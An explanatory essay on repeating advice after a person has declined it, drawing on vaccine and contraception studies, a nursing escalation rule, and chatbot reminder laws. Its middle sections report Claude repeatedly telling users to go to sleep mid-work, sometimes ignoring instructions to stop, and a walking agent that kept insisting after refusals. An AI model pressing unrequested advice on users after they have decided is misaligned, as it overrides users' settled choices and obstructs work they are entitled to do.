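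The clinician brought up the vaccines in 93 of the visits, and 38 of those parents, or 41 percent, resisted. Half of the clinicians who met resistance repeated their recommendation, saying, for instance, "He really needs these shots." The others accepted the parent's answer or offered a compromise, such as splitting the injections between visits. Of the 19 parents who heard the recommendation again, 9 accepted it immediately. A questionnaire had identified 11 of the 19 as hesitant about vaccines, and 3 of those 11 accepted, compared with 6 of the other 8.

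Nine out of 19 is a much higher rate than the one in eight for repeated reminders on a doctor's screen. But Opel and colleagues defined resistance broadly, counting refusals such as "I don't want him vaccinated today" but also "I don't know", "We're flying tomorrow" and "That's a lot of shots." A parent who says she doesn't know hasn't decided yet. If a parent mentions a flight and the clinician replies that the baby can safely fly after an injection, he is answering her concern, and few people would call that pressure.

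It therefore matters whether the parents who changed their minds had refused or only hesitated, and the published figures conflict. According to the 2013 paper, clinicians repeated the recommendation after 80 percent of outright refusals (16 parents) but only 17 percent of milder responses (3 parents). *The Influence of Provider Communication Behaviors on Parental Vaccine Acceptance* (Opel, Mangione-Smith and colleagues, 2015) examined what parents had agreed to by the end of the same visits. Fourteen of the 38 resisting parents had accepted every vaccine, and clinicians had repeated the recommendation to 13 of them. None of the 14 had refused outright. But the 2013 figures include only 3 parents who heard the recommendation again without having refused outright, not 13. Perhaps one of the papers swapped the two groups. If the 2015 account is right, persistence persuaded some hesitant parents,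 but no parent who had refused outright went on to accept every vaccine.

### Persuaded or worn down

Even if the figures were consistent, the videos couldn't show why parents agreed, and the researchers didn't ask them. A mother may say "okay" because she has just learned that whooping cough can kill a baby, or because her son is screaming and she wants to go home. The researchers also counted "Whooping cough can be a killer" and "He really needs these shots" as the same kind of response, although only the first gives the parent a reason.

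The clinicians also decided which parents to press. Some had known the families for months and may have persisted with parents who seemed likely to agree anyway. In 2015, Opel and colleagues adjusted for differences between families, and the link between persistence and acceptance was no longer statistically significant. However, there were too few parents to rule out an effect.

Parents rated the visit afterward on 15 items, including the clinician's respect for their decisions about vaccines. Parents whom the clinician had pressed did not give significantly lower ratings. This is some evidence that the pressing did not wear them down, since parents who felt worn down might have rated the visit lower. But the average score was about 95 out of 105, which suggests that few parents gave low ratings on any item.

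How the clinician opened the subject had a clearer effect on the ratings. Some said "Well, we have to do some shots", while others asked "What do you want to do about shots?" Parents resisted 26 percent of the time after the first opening and 83 percent after the second, but they were much more likely to rate the visit highly when the clinician had asked. Part of the difference in resistance may be because clinicians tended to ask parents they already knew were doubtful. Still, the results suggest that a message can pressure someone even before it is repeated.

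The child's next appointment might help show whether the parent was persuaded or worn down. A parent who learned something about whooping cough should return more willingly, while one who gave in to get out of the room might avoid the clinic.

### Later vaccine studies

Later observational studies also linked persistence with acceptance. *Parent provider communication of HPV vaccine hesitancy* analysed recordings of 43 visits in Dallas about the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine. When clinicians responded to undecided parents only with persistence, 17 of 18 adolescents got the vaccine that day, compared with none when clinicians only gave way. Hofstetter, Robinson and colleagues (2017) found a similar link for flu vaccines, and again parents' ratings of the visit didn't differ significantly. The Dallas study used a better measure by counting injections instead of verbal agreement, but clinicians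 in both studies still chose which parents to press.

A randomised trial avoids that problem by assigning clinics to different approaches. Opel, Robinson and colleagues (2025) ran one at 24 clinics in Washington State and Colorado, reported in *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake*. Clinicians in half the clinics learned to open the conversation by assuming the child would have the vaccines. If a parent resisted, they switched to motivational interviewing, in which the clinician explores the person's own reasons and doubts instead of arguing. The other clinics carried on as usual.

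The analysis covered 937 children whose parents had negative attitudes to vaccines. By the age of 19 months, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they had spent behind schedule. In Washington, 30 percent of children in the trained clinics had received every vaccine on time, compared with 17 percent in the other group, but there was no such gain in Colorado. The trial was also too small, because children within a clinic were more alike than expected. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 62 clinics.

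The trial did not isolate the effect of repetition, because clinicians in the ordinary clinics were free to repeat themselves and those in the trained clinics had learned to do something else. So there is still no good experimental evidence on whether simply recommending a childhood vaccine again changes a parent's mind. A commentary, *Recognising and Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy That Is Not Always Directly Voiced*, suggests one reason such training can disappoint. Worried parents often ask what sounds like a technical question, such as whether a vaccine can wait a few months, and the clinician answers it correctly without noticing the worry behind it.

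Never returning to the subject also has drawbacks. In *Facilitators and barriers of HPV vaccination*, which draws on interviews in rural Georgia, one parent had declined the vaccine because she didn't know enough about it, and the doctor had offered nothing more. Another described clinicians who never raised it again after an initial "no". The first parent had hardly made a settled choice and would have welcomed a second conversation with more information. But *Parents' and informal caregivers' experiences of accessing childhood vaccination services*, a review of British research, found that some parents were happy to get vaccine reminders while others took them as pressure to comply.

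### When patients describe advice as pressure

Vaccine researchers mostly count how many people accept vaccination, while contraception researchers have more often asked patients how the advice felt. For years, US guidelines encouraged clinicians to recommend the most effective methods first, especially implants and intrauterine devices (IUDs), which are long-lasting methods that a clinician has to insert.

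In *Healthcare Provider-Based Contraceptive Coercion*, Swan and Cannon (2024) surveyed 1,197 people in the United States, 95 percent of them women, who had discussed contraception with a health professional. Eighteen percent reported coercion in their most recent such conversation, and 42 percent said they had experienced it at some point in their lives. About a third had felt pressure to use contraception, while 16 percent had felt pressure not to. The participants came from a paid online panel that deliberately included more people from minorities, so these aren't exact national rates. The survey didn't count how often a clinician had repeated the advice.

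Some of the written answers do describe repetition. A woman in her late twenties said that after her daughter's birth she told staff she didn't want to go back on birth control because she disliked how it made her body feel, but they "sort of didn't take no for an answer". Another woman explained that hormones gave her bad side effects, and turned down two alternatives. Her doctor replied that she expected to see the woman pregnant before long unless she picked something better. Both women had given a reason, and the doctor's reply also expressed the kind of distrust that Tsai objects to.

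In the Canadian study *Trust, autonomy, and informed consent*, a 25-year-old recalled a physician "constantly pushing birth control" even after hearing that the patient wasn't sexually active and didn't need it. The physician should have accepted that answer until something changed.

Pressure can also drive people away from the contraceptive method a clinician prefers. *A qualitative analysis of Medicaid beneficiaries perceptions of prenatal and immediate postpartum contraception counseling* quotes Destiny, a 23-year-old whose clinicians kept recommending an IUD. She remembered the advice as "Mirena, Mirena, Mirena", a brand of IUD, and wondered what the clinicians were getting out of it. She chose condoms instead, which are less effective. *You better use the safer one… leave this one* describes an 18-year-old in Ethiopia who wanted a three-month injection, but a health worker insisted on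 a five-year implant. She refused it and left.

The clearest numbers come from interviews with abortion patients as they left clinics in eight countries. In *The association of quality contraceptive counseling measures with postabortion contraceptive method acceptance and choice*, 14 percent of those who had received contraceptive advice reported pressure to accept a particular method. Patients who reported pressure had twice the odds of leaving with a method, but 40 percent lower odds of feeling that the choice was their own. The researchers didn't watch the consultations, so they can't say exactly what the staff did, but the results fit what one would expect if some patients agreed because they were worn down.

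The contrast with vaccines is partly due to the decisions themselves. As Opel and colleagues noted in 2013, doctors don't usually share a decision with the patient when only one option is medically acceptable, and they consider this true of childhood vaccines, although parents' values matter too. The child, who can't choose, bears most of the risk of not being vaccinated, and may also infect others. Contraception offers many acceptable options, and the best one depends on things the patient knows best, such as how much a side effect bothers her. A clinician who knows that an IUD is more effective than condoms may still be wrong about what Destiny should use.

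Resigning from a job is more like choosing contraception, because the assistant may have information on how long people typically take to find work, but only the user knows how bad the job is.

Clinicians can also override a patient's settled choice because they worry the patient will regret it. One woman in Swan and Cannon's survey, in her late thirties with two children, asked for sterilization. She was told it was out of the question because she "might get married again". An assistant that asks "Might you regret this?" after the user has decided is making a similar guess about what they will want later.

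### The two-challenge rule

TeamSTEPPS, a US teamwork training programme for health care, teaches the two-challenge rule. Under this rule, a team member who sees a danger to a patient must voice the concern at least twice if the first attempt gets no adequate response. If the second attempt also fails, the team member takes the concern to a supervisor or someone else who can act.

The rule exists because colleagues often don't hear a first warning, or don't understand it as one. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, staff described hinting at problems to avoid frightening awake patients. Hints could fail when the team leader was distracted or exhausted. One participant asked questions to signal her worry about an anxious patient, but the team didn't pick up on them. Another said nothing to the doctor in charge and brought in the obstetrician on call.

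A second challenge should also do more than reword the first. A medical student in *Implementing successful interprofessional communication opportunities in health care education* described a training exercise in which someone was performing CPR incorrectly. The team asked politely the first time, and the second time they added a fact showing why they were sure there was a problem.

The rule also helps people who are afraid to speak. Nurses may stay silent because they fear retaliation or expect a senior doctor to ignore them, according to *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway*, which describes a hospital's system for passing urgent concerns up the hierarchy. Training seems to help. *Trade-offs between voice and silence* cites an experiment in which trainee anaesthetists who learned the rule challenged other doctors more often and more effectively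 in simulated operations. A conversational assistant doesn't need this help to speak up.

The rule's first purpose, making sure that someone has heard, does apply to conversational AI. If the user with the resignation letter never reacted to the first mention of income, that is a reason to mention it once more, preferably with a relevant fact, but not after the user has answered.

On a health-care team, acknowledging a concern doesn't settle it. A surgeon who replies "I know, carry on" may still be about to injure a patient whom the nurse shares a duty to protect. She is entitled to go over the surgeon's head because the patient bears the risk. By contrast, a user who resigns is mostly risking their own income, and no supervisor has authority over that decision. If the assistant took its concern to someone else, such as the user's partner, it would betray a confidence.

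The answer would change if the user were the only nurse on a night ward and planned to walk out at midnight without telling anyone. The user could still resign, but leaving suddenly would put patients at risk. If the user dismissed a first warning about that risk, the assistant would have good reason to give a second.

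## Claude telling users to go to sleep

From at least March 2026, users reported that Claude kept telling them to go to sleep, often in the middle of their work and sometimes several times in one session. Nobody seems to have decided that it should do this, whereas hospitals choose which alerts their doctors see, and a training programme teaches nurses to warn of a danger twice.

By mid-May, Reddit had hundreds of reports of Claude telling users to go to sleep, according to *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some messages said only "get some rest", while others were warmer and more personal. One read, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…" Another user complained that Claude often did this "at like 8:30 in the morning", suggesting that they carry on in the morning. PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026)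 describes a programmer whose late-night session Claude tried to end because "your work will be better after some sleep". The programmer resented "unsolicited bedtime enforcement" from a work tool.

Some users found the reminders "thoughtful", and someone who has lost track of time at two in the morning may well be glad of one. The reports don't show how many people felt this way, and people who like the reminders have less reason to post about them than people who are fed up with them.

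Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" and wrote that the company hoped to fix it in future models. Some users told Claude to stop or added an instruction to their settings. This worked for some, but others reported that Claude carried on. One instruction, relayed by PCWorld, forbids any comment on the user's sleep, energy or wellbeing, or on the time of day. This is a drastic remedy because it also blocks a remark the user might have wanted.

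It isn't clear whether later models still do this. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) sets out the instructions that its apps gave a later model as of 9 November, which neither encourage nor forbid advice about sleep. This is weak evidence either way, because McAllister spoke of fixing the models, and a fix made in training needn't appear in the instructions. In a safety report, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5, another later model, performed similarly to earlier models on prompts about user wellbeing. But the sleep advice also appeared in conversations about code, so a model could do well on those prompts and still tell programmers to go to sleep. Running the same long sessions through old and new models and counting the reminders would show whether the behavior has changed.

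### Guesses about the cause

PCWorld reported that even Anthropic wasn't sure why Claude did this, and the explanations that outsiders have offered are speculation.

Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested that Claude may be repeating a phrase that fits the situation, because it has learned from a huge number of books in which people need sleep and get it at night. But other companies' models presumably learn from similar books, so this doesn't explain why the complaints were about Claude.

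A more likely source seems to be a later stage of training, in which Anthropic rewards Claude for appropriate answers in sensitive conversations, based on people's feedback and the company's own ideas about Claude's character. If that process rewarded caring remarks to distressed users, the habit could have spread to conversations about code. There is no direct evidence that it did, but OpenAI has described a similar case in which ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. The company blamed instructions for a "nerdy" personality that had carried over into the training of later models.

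Leo Derikiants, co-founder of a small AI lab, suggested that the cause might be the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes these for its apps, so outsiders can partly check his theory. In *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), Anthropic asks one of the affected models to look after the user's "mental and physical wellbeing" throughout a conversation. The text doesn't mention sleep or breaks, though a model might stretch "physical wellbeing" to cover bedtime. This wording is from November, and the instructions in force in the spring may have been different. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to these instructions don't apply to the API, which programmers use to connect their own software to Claude. A researcher could therefore test the theory by looking for the same behaviour there.

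The November instructions also tell Claude to respect a user's wish to end the conversation and not to ask them to stay. That rules out the farewell tactics of companion chatbots, but there is no matching rule for a user who wants to keep working.

Derikiants's other guess was that the model may drift towards closing phrases, such as "good night", as its context window fills up. The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can refer to at once. This would fit complaints from long sessions. But long sessions are also more likely to run late, so a fair test would compare long afternoon sessions with short ones at night. Derikiants added that a definite answer would need research by Anthropic.

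Some users suspected that Anthropic had added the behavior deliberately, either to protect people's health or to save computing power. The second theory makes some sense, since a subscriber who pays a flat fee costs the company more the longer they work. Quiroz-Gutierrez considered both theories unlikely, because Claude has no information about how much someone has been using it and Anthropic had just arranged for much more computing capacity. McAllister's hope for a fix also suggests that the company hadn't planned the behavior.

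### The long conversation reminder

Anthropic had already annoyed some users in 2025 with a text it called the "long conversation reminder", which it added to the user's message once a conversation grew long enough. The text was meant for Claude, but users could read it if they opened the display of Claude's reasoning.

The reminder told Claude not to open a reply by calling an idea good or fascinating, to evaluate the user's theories critically, and to avoid reinforcing the beliefs of anyone who showed signs of mania or psychosis. *The Long Conversation Problem*, a fierce critique by Fitzgerald, describes users who saw Claude turn from a collaborator into a suspicious critic. One complained that every long conversation became "a meta discussion about how annoying the long conversation reminders are". The article doesn't count these cases, so it can't show how common they were.

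The reminder had a reasonable aim, since an assistant that praises every idea for five hours is being sycophantic and may strengthen a delusion. But the length of a conversation is a poor sign of either problem. Someone who has spent five hours plotting a novel would get the same reminder as someone losing touch with reality. The novelist, who has shown no sign of psychosis, might reasonably feel insulted. This is close to Tsai's complaint about help that expresses distrust. According to Fitzgerald, the reminder also appeared several times in one conversation, once right after a discussion of how harmful it was.

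Fitzgerald wants safety measures to work where users can't see them. Hiding the reminder would spare users the insult of reading it, but Claude might still turn cold halfway through a conversation, and they wouldn't know why. It would be better to send the reminder only when something the user has written is concerning.

Anthropic still uses a long conversation reminder. In its November instructions for Opus 5, Anthropic describes the reminder as a way to help Claude keep to its instructions, and tells Claude to follow it when relevant and otherwise continue normally. No evidence links the reminder to the sleep advice, but because it appears only in long conversations, it would be an obvious thing for Anthropic to check.

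### One night of reminders

Suppose Ines is repairing a payroll program that has to run at 6 a.m. At 1 a.m. Claude answers her question about the code and adds that it's late and she would work better after some sleep. She replies that she'll sleep after the 6 a.m. run. At 2 a.m., and again at 3, Claude tells her to get some rest. The following day, rested, she opens the same conversation at 8:30 a.m., and Claude suggests that she go to bed and carry on tomorrow.

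The one o'clock message is a fair reflection prompt because it's late, Ines might not have noticed, and tired people make mistakes with payroll. Her reply shows that she understood the concern and has settled on staying up, and she gives both a reason and a plan for sleeping later.

At two o'clock Claude raises the concern again. An hour has passed, but Ines took that into account when she said she would work until six. The advice also doesn't help with what she asked for, because she can't both go to bed and finish on time. The three o'clock message has the same faults, and by then she has learned that answering doesn't help. If she typed a command at three that would erase the real pay records instead of a test copy, Claude would have a new reason to interrupt and should warn her.

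Ines's reply is normally still part of the text the model works from, so poor memory probably doesn't explain the repeats. The real message that ended "for the THIRD time tonight" included a count, which suggests that the earlier reminders were available too. Forgetting is a more likely explanation when the user has started a new conversation.

Software faults can also make an assistant forget. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear Claude's old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) explains that a bug repeated this at every later turn, which made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive". This happened close to the time of the sleep complaints, but nothing else connects them. The bug also cleared Claude's reasoning, whereas Ines's reply is in her own message.

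The half past eight message simply gets the time wrong. Anthropic says its apps give Claude information such as the current date at the start of each conversation. Even if that included the hour, it would be out of date when Ines came back. The model then has to guess the time from the conversation, which may be why people got bedtime messages in the morning. A clock would fix this, but it wouldn't prevent the messages at two and three, when it really was late.

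### How people react to a single message

The sleep advice was usually kind, which may have made it easier to accept. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested how the style of a chatbot's advice affects reactance. In the study, 158 US adults imagined that they were about to do something unwise, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Each participant told a chatbot their plan, and the chatbot tried to correct them in one or two sentences written by GPT-4o.

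The researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot with one of three styles. The direct chatbot told people what they should and shouldn't do. The polite one used phrases such as "I respect your choice, but have you considered". The third used what the researchers call verbal leakage, seeming to let its disapproval slip out and then correcting itself. Each participant had two conversations, one about a personal matter (diet, sleep or money) and one about a matter that affects society, such as saving water. They then rated the message on seven-point scales.

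| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Surprise | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.26 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 3.44 |
| Verbal leakage | 2.39 | 2.83 | 2.52 | 3.00 |

The researchers compared the styles using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. The polite message aroused less anger than the direct one (d = 0.70) and verbal leakage (d = 0.64). It also felt like less of a threat to freedom than either (d = 0.77 and 0.90, respectively). The styles didn't differ significantly in ratings of whether the message grabbed people's attention and made them stop and think, so politeness seems to have done little to weaken it. However, participants found the polite chatbot unsurprising and sometimes boring, which could matter if they heard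 from it every night.

Even the direct message scored only 2.45 for anger, well towards the "disagree" end of the scale. A single blunt sentence from a chatbot doesn't seem to upset people much, at least in an imagined situation. But the people who complained about Claude had real work to finish, and many had heard the advice more than once.

The experiment can't separate those two causes because the conversation ended after the chatbot's advice, so nobody refused the advice and then heard it again. The scenarios also made the chatbot's advice easier to accept than Claude's. In the published examples, the imagined person had already decided to follow the recommendation, such as eating less salt, and was about to break that resolution. The chatbot was in effect reminding people of their own plan, whereas Ines hadn't planned to be in bed by one.

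Cox and colleagues also cite two earlier findings relevant to the sleep advice. Meinhardt and colleagues found that prompts to spend less time on social media caused reactance when people thought the prompts were wrong for their situation. A bedtime message is clearly wrong for someone eating breakfast. Carpenter and Pascual found that people felt less threatened by a direct request, and were more likely to comply, when it ended with a reminder that they were free to refuse. The reminder probably wouldn't still work the third time, because someone who has already refused twice has reason to doubt that refusing is an option.

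### An agent that looped

*Graphing the Everyday* (Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when people do push back against a voice assistant. The researchers built an agent that asks people about their day and looks for free time when they could go for a walk. A language model generates what the agent says, while a separate program sets a goal for each stage of the conversation and determines when to move on. The 16 participants each talked to the agent alone in a laboratory, then discussed the experience with the researchers.

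The researchers sorted participants' feedback into 221 remarks. The most common, with 29 mentions, was that the conversation felt natural, but 14 remarks described the agent as too fixed on its goal and 12 were about repetition. One participant "told it many times I don't need help from it", but it still insisted on giving a time. Another had already described a fixed schedule and then heard the same question about three times, which felt like talking to someone who didn't understand. A third observed that "humans don't ask things twice", although people do repeat questions, usually while showing that they heard the first answer.

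The agent also made mistakes about time. One participant said they would start studying at two o'clock, and the system listed them as free from two until six. Others turned down slots when they were free, sometimes because they knew they would be tired. A calendar doesn't show when someone will be tired, just as the hour didn't show whether Ines should stop work.

Afterwards, the researchers showed participants the agent's internal records. The participant who had been asked the same question three times noticed that the instructions behind the agent's replies seemed to have captured the context better than the conversation had. So the system may have stored the answer correctly and still asked again because its goal hadn't changed. Claude's sleep advice may have a quite different cause, but better memory alone might not stop the repetition in either case.

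The repeated questions also changed how long the conversation felt. Participants who got stuck in a loop wanted to cut it to two or three minutes, while one who didn't get stuck thought the length was perfect.

### An agent whose check-ins people used

*Having Lunch Now* (Abbas, Wohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which 12 graduate students used PITCH, an agent that messaged them every morning and evening at times they chose. In the morning PITCH asked about their plans for the day, such as writing a paragraph of a literature review, and in the evening it asked how those plans had gone. The designers capped each message at 30 words because early versions had asked too many follow-up questions.

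PITCH gave some of the same advice as Claude, such as taking breaks. Ten of the 12 students followed at least one suggestion, and some called its messages helpful. Students could also negotiate with it. When one said a suggestion didn't fit their schedule, PITCH offered an alternative, which the student accepted. Another told PITCH that breaks were more distracting than helpful.

On average, the students left a message unanswered in about 24 percent of their turns in a conversation and accepted a suggestion in 8.6 percent. Abbas and colleagues also found that PITCH could be rigid, promised things it couldn't do, and sometimes sent its next message too early. The students had volunteered to try a productivity agent and received $50, so they were probably more patient than someone with a deadline.

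People put up with prompts partly because they signed up for them. But the participants in the walking study had also agreed to talk to an agent about their day, and some were still annoyed. The subject matter alone doesn't determine how people react either, since both PITCH and Claude told people to rest.

The systems differed more clearly in how the user's answer affected the next message. PITCH's evening question depended on what the student had said that morning, so a student who had dropped the literature review for a grant application would be asked about the grant. The walking agent often asked the same thing whatever people answered, and Claude would have given Ines the same advice at two o'clock if she had never replied. People have some control over the conversation, and a reason to answer properly, when their answers change what comes next. It makes sense for them to stop reading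 messages that stay the same regardless, such as the break reminders that some laws require at set intervals.

PITCH also asked about things the students wanted to do. A question about an unfinished paragraph can be unwelcome at nine in the evening, but it helps the student follow their own plan. Ines could similarly ask Claude to remind her at half past five to stop and test the program. She would probably be glad of the reminder even if she had forgotten asking for it.

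These comparisons draw on small studies of different systems, none of which varied the number of repeats. A direct test would recruit people working late on their own projects. One group would get a single suggestion to rest, another would get the same suggestion again after answering, and a third would get a second message only if it responded to what they had said. The next afternoon, after everyone had slept, researchers would ask participants whether they were glad of the messages.

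## Safety reminders and crisis referrals that chatbots repeat

Lawmakers in the United States and China have required companion chatbots to repeat certain messages, whereas Anthropic apparently never planned Claude's bedtime advice. Some of the required messages remind users that they are talking to software, or that they have been talking for a long time. Others refer users who mention suicide to a crisis line. The people who receive these messages may be lonely, young or in danger, so the objections to asking someone twice about the rent may not apply.

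### New York and California

New York's law took effect in November 2025 and covers users of all ages. *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the operator of an AI companion to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The operator must give this notice, in speech or in writing, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

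The law excludes many chatbots. According to JD Supra's *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, these include systems that a business uses solely for customer service and systems that mainly provide research or technical assistance. An assistant that drafts resignation letters is therefore probably exempt, but it is less clear whether it remains exempt when some of its users start treating it as a friend.

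California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a notice at least every three hours of a continuing interaction when the operator knows the user is a minor, according to the enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The notice must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, would have required notices every three hours for all users.

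California also defines companion chatbots more broadly than New York does. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, California's definition covers systems capable of meeting a person's social needs, even if their makers built them for something else. The law could therefore apply to general-purpose assistants.

Suppose Daniel, an adult in New York, talks to a companion chatbot for three and a half hours every evening. He gets one notice when he starts and another after three hours, which makes 730 a year, all repeating something he already knew on the first evening. If he instead talked to it for five hours a day in 20-minute sessions, he might see only the first notice each day. That depends on whether a short break ends a "continuing" interaction and restarts the three-hour count. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that California's law leaves this unclear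 too.

### Other states and China

By late August 2026, 12 states had enacted laws that set a fixed interval for chatbot reminders, according to *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). The table groups them by who gets the reminders and how often.

| Minimum frequency | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for all users, every hour for minors | Connecticut, Georgia, Washington |
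| Every three hours for minors | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every hour for minors | Hawaii |

Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Oregon's reminder for minors suggests taking a break, whereas Washington's states only that the chatbot isn't human. The US House has passed a bill, the KIDS Act, that would set a nationwide interval of three hours between reminders. MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that California added further limits on teenagers' interactions with chatbots in September.

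Some lawmakers wanted far more reminders. A failed Oklahoma bill would have required one every 30 minutes for minors. An early draft from the Oregon Legislature would have put a notice that the companion was artificial before every response. Daniel would have seen that notice 60 times in an evening when his companion sent him 60 messages.

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, and exclude work assistants and customer service tools that don't. Article 18 requires a reminder about time spent after every two hours of continuous use, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). A provider that notices signs of excessive dependence must also display a prominent notice that the content comes from AI. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for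 AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes both requirements as duties toward dependent users, but in the translation the two-hour reminder applies to everyone.

A reminder about time can be useful more than once, because people absorbed in a conversation lose track of time. Someone who last checked the clock after two hours may not realize that four have passed. But a reminder that the chatbot is not human repeats the same fact each time, so Daniel is likely to become habituated to it and stop reading it, as people do with security warnings.

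A notice that the chatbot isn't human also doesn't require anything from Daniel, so it can't wear him down into agreeing to something. Everyone gets it at the same interval, so it doesn't imply any particular doubt about him. Claude's advice to go to bed was more personal and therefore easier to resent. But a notice sent on a schedule, whoever is reading, may also reach someone at a very bad moment.

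### ChatGPT's break reminders

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would start suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows an example pop-up that begins "Just checking in" and asks whether this is a good time for a break, with two buttons labelled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

OpenAI did not say how long a session must last before the box appears. It promised to keep adjusting "when and how" the reminders show up, but it doesn't seem to have since published the interval or any figures on whether people take the breaks.

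The box is easier to recognise at a glance than a remark in the middle of the assistant's answer, and it doesn't include a guess that the user is tired. But it gives the time spent chatting only as "a while", which is less useful than the number of hours. The example also has no button for someone who has already decided how long to stay. Ines, who was repairing the payroll program until six, could press "Keep chatting" but couldn't ask for the next reminder at half past five.

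Counting how many people press "Keep chatting" wouldn't show whether the reminder works, because some people think about the time first and others press the button without reading. OpenAI could learn more by comparing users who saw the reminder with users who never did.

OpenAI writes in the same post that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. The company also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. A break has little effect on that measure, since a user who leaves tonight and comes back tomorrow still counts as a daily user. A company that measures its companion app's success by the length of each conversation has less reason to want its break reminders to work.

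### The case against reminding people that a chatbot isn't human

The strongest criticism of the American laws comes from Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University. They argued in a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that required reminders may not work and could harm some users.

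The laws rest partly on the idea that reminding people what a chatbot is makes them less attached to it. But Laestadius told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that she and Campos-Castillo had studied users of Replika, whose maker openly sells it as an AI. These users formed long-term friendships and romances with it while fully aware that it wasn't human.

A reminder that a chatbot isn't human might even deepen a person's attachment to it. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip about them at work. Confiding tends to make people feel closer to whoever or whatever they confide in. If the notice reminds Daniel that no person is listening, he may tell the chatbot more and grow fonder of it.

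This argument partly conflicts with the first one. If Daniel already knows that the chatbot is software, it isn't obvious why another notice would make him confide more. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo could reply that the notice makes him think about what he already knows. But thinking about it might also cool his feelings, as the lawmakers hope. Without an experiment, it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

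Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could distress people and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. Other researchers have described a "bittersweet paradox" in which people draw comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it isn't a person. A reminder of this could worsen the loneliness of someone who feels that nobody else cares about them.

The evidence for that last warning is indirect. Replika users told the researchers that they were especially distressed when the chatbot behaved erratically and broke the illusion, and some described feeling suicidal afterwards. A companion suddenly acting out of character is probably more shocking than a line of standard text at the top of the screen. But a notice in the companion's own voice would be closer to what upset them, and New York's law allows a spoken notice. An operator worried about this could display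 the notice outside the conversation, as a message from the company.

The wording of a reminder may matter as much as its timing. In *Ask the expert*, Higley (2026) says New York's law requires a statement that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted section contains no such requirement. This is fortunate if Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are right, because Daniel would probably find "I can't feel anything for you" much more painful than "You are talking to an AI".

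### The replies and the missing trial

In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York State Assembly member Alex Bores accepts that users know they are talking to a chatbot, but argues that they start to treat it as if it had emotions and that the reminder interrupts this process. On this view, a brief interruption is enough, even if the notice tells Daniel nothing new.

Laestadius partly agrees about the psychology. She told Kokal that people can know a chatbot isn't human and still feel that it is "a bit sentient". A reminder could address that feeling, but one stating only that the chatbot is "not a human" may not, since Daniel could accept it and still believe that his companion misses him.

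Others want more reminders. An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to include them. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations, instead of a single disclosure, and for referral to human support when a user shows signs of risk. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry most about reminders in such conversations.

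But the two sides agree about honesty. Laestadius thinks a chatbot should never lie about being an AI, and would prohibit marketing that leaves doubt about whether it is one. If Daniel asks whether he is talking to a person, he should get a true answer however lonely he is. The two sides disagree about reminders he hasn't asked for, and Laestadius wants research on when to send them.

There appears to be no published trial of these reminders at any interval. Laestadius explains that the people of most concern are in emotional crisis, which researchers can't easily reproduce in a laboratory, and that ethics boards would hesitate to approve experiments on them. The chatbot companies have the relevant data, and she would like them to share it and commit to publishing the results, whatever they are.

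A more modest trial seems possible. Researchers could recruit adults who use companion chatbots and aren't in crisis, then randomly vary the wording of the notices they see, or whether the notices appear inside the conversation or at the edge of the screen. After a month, they could compare how lonely the participants felt, how much they confided and how much time they spent with other people. The results would show whether the notices help users who aren't in crisis, but wouldn't settle what is safe for those who are.

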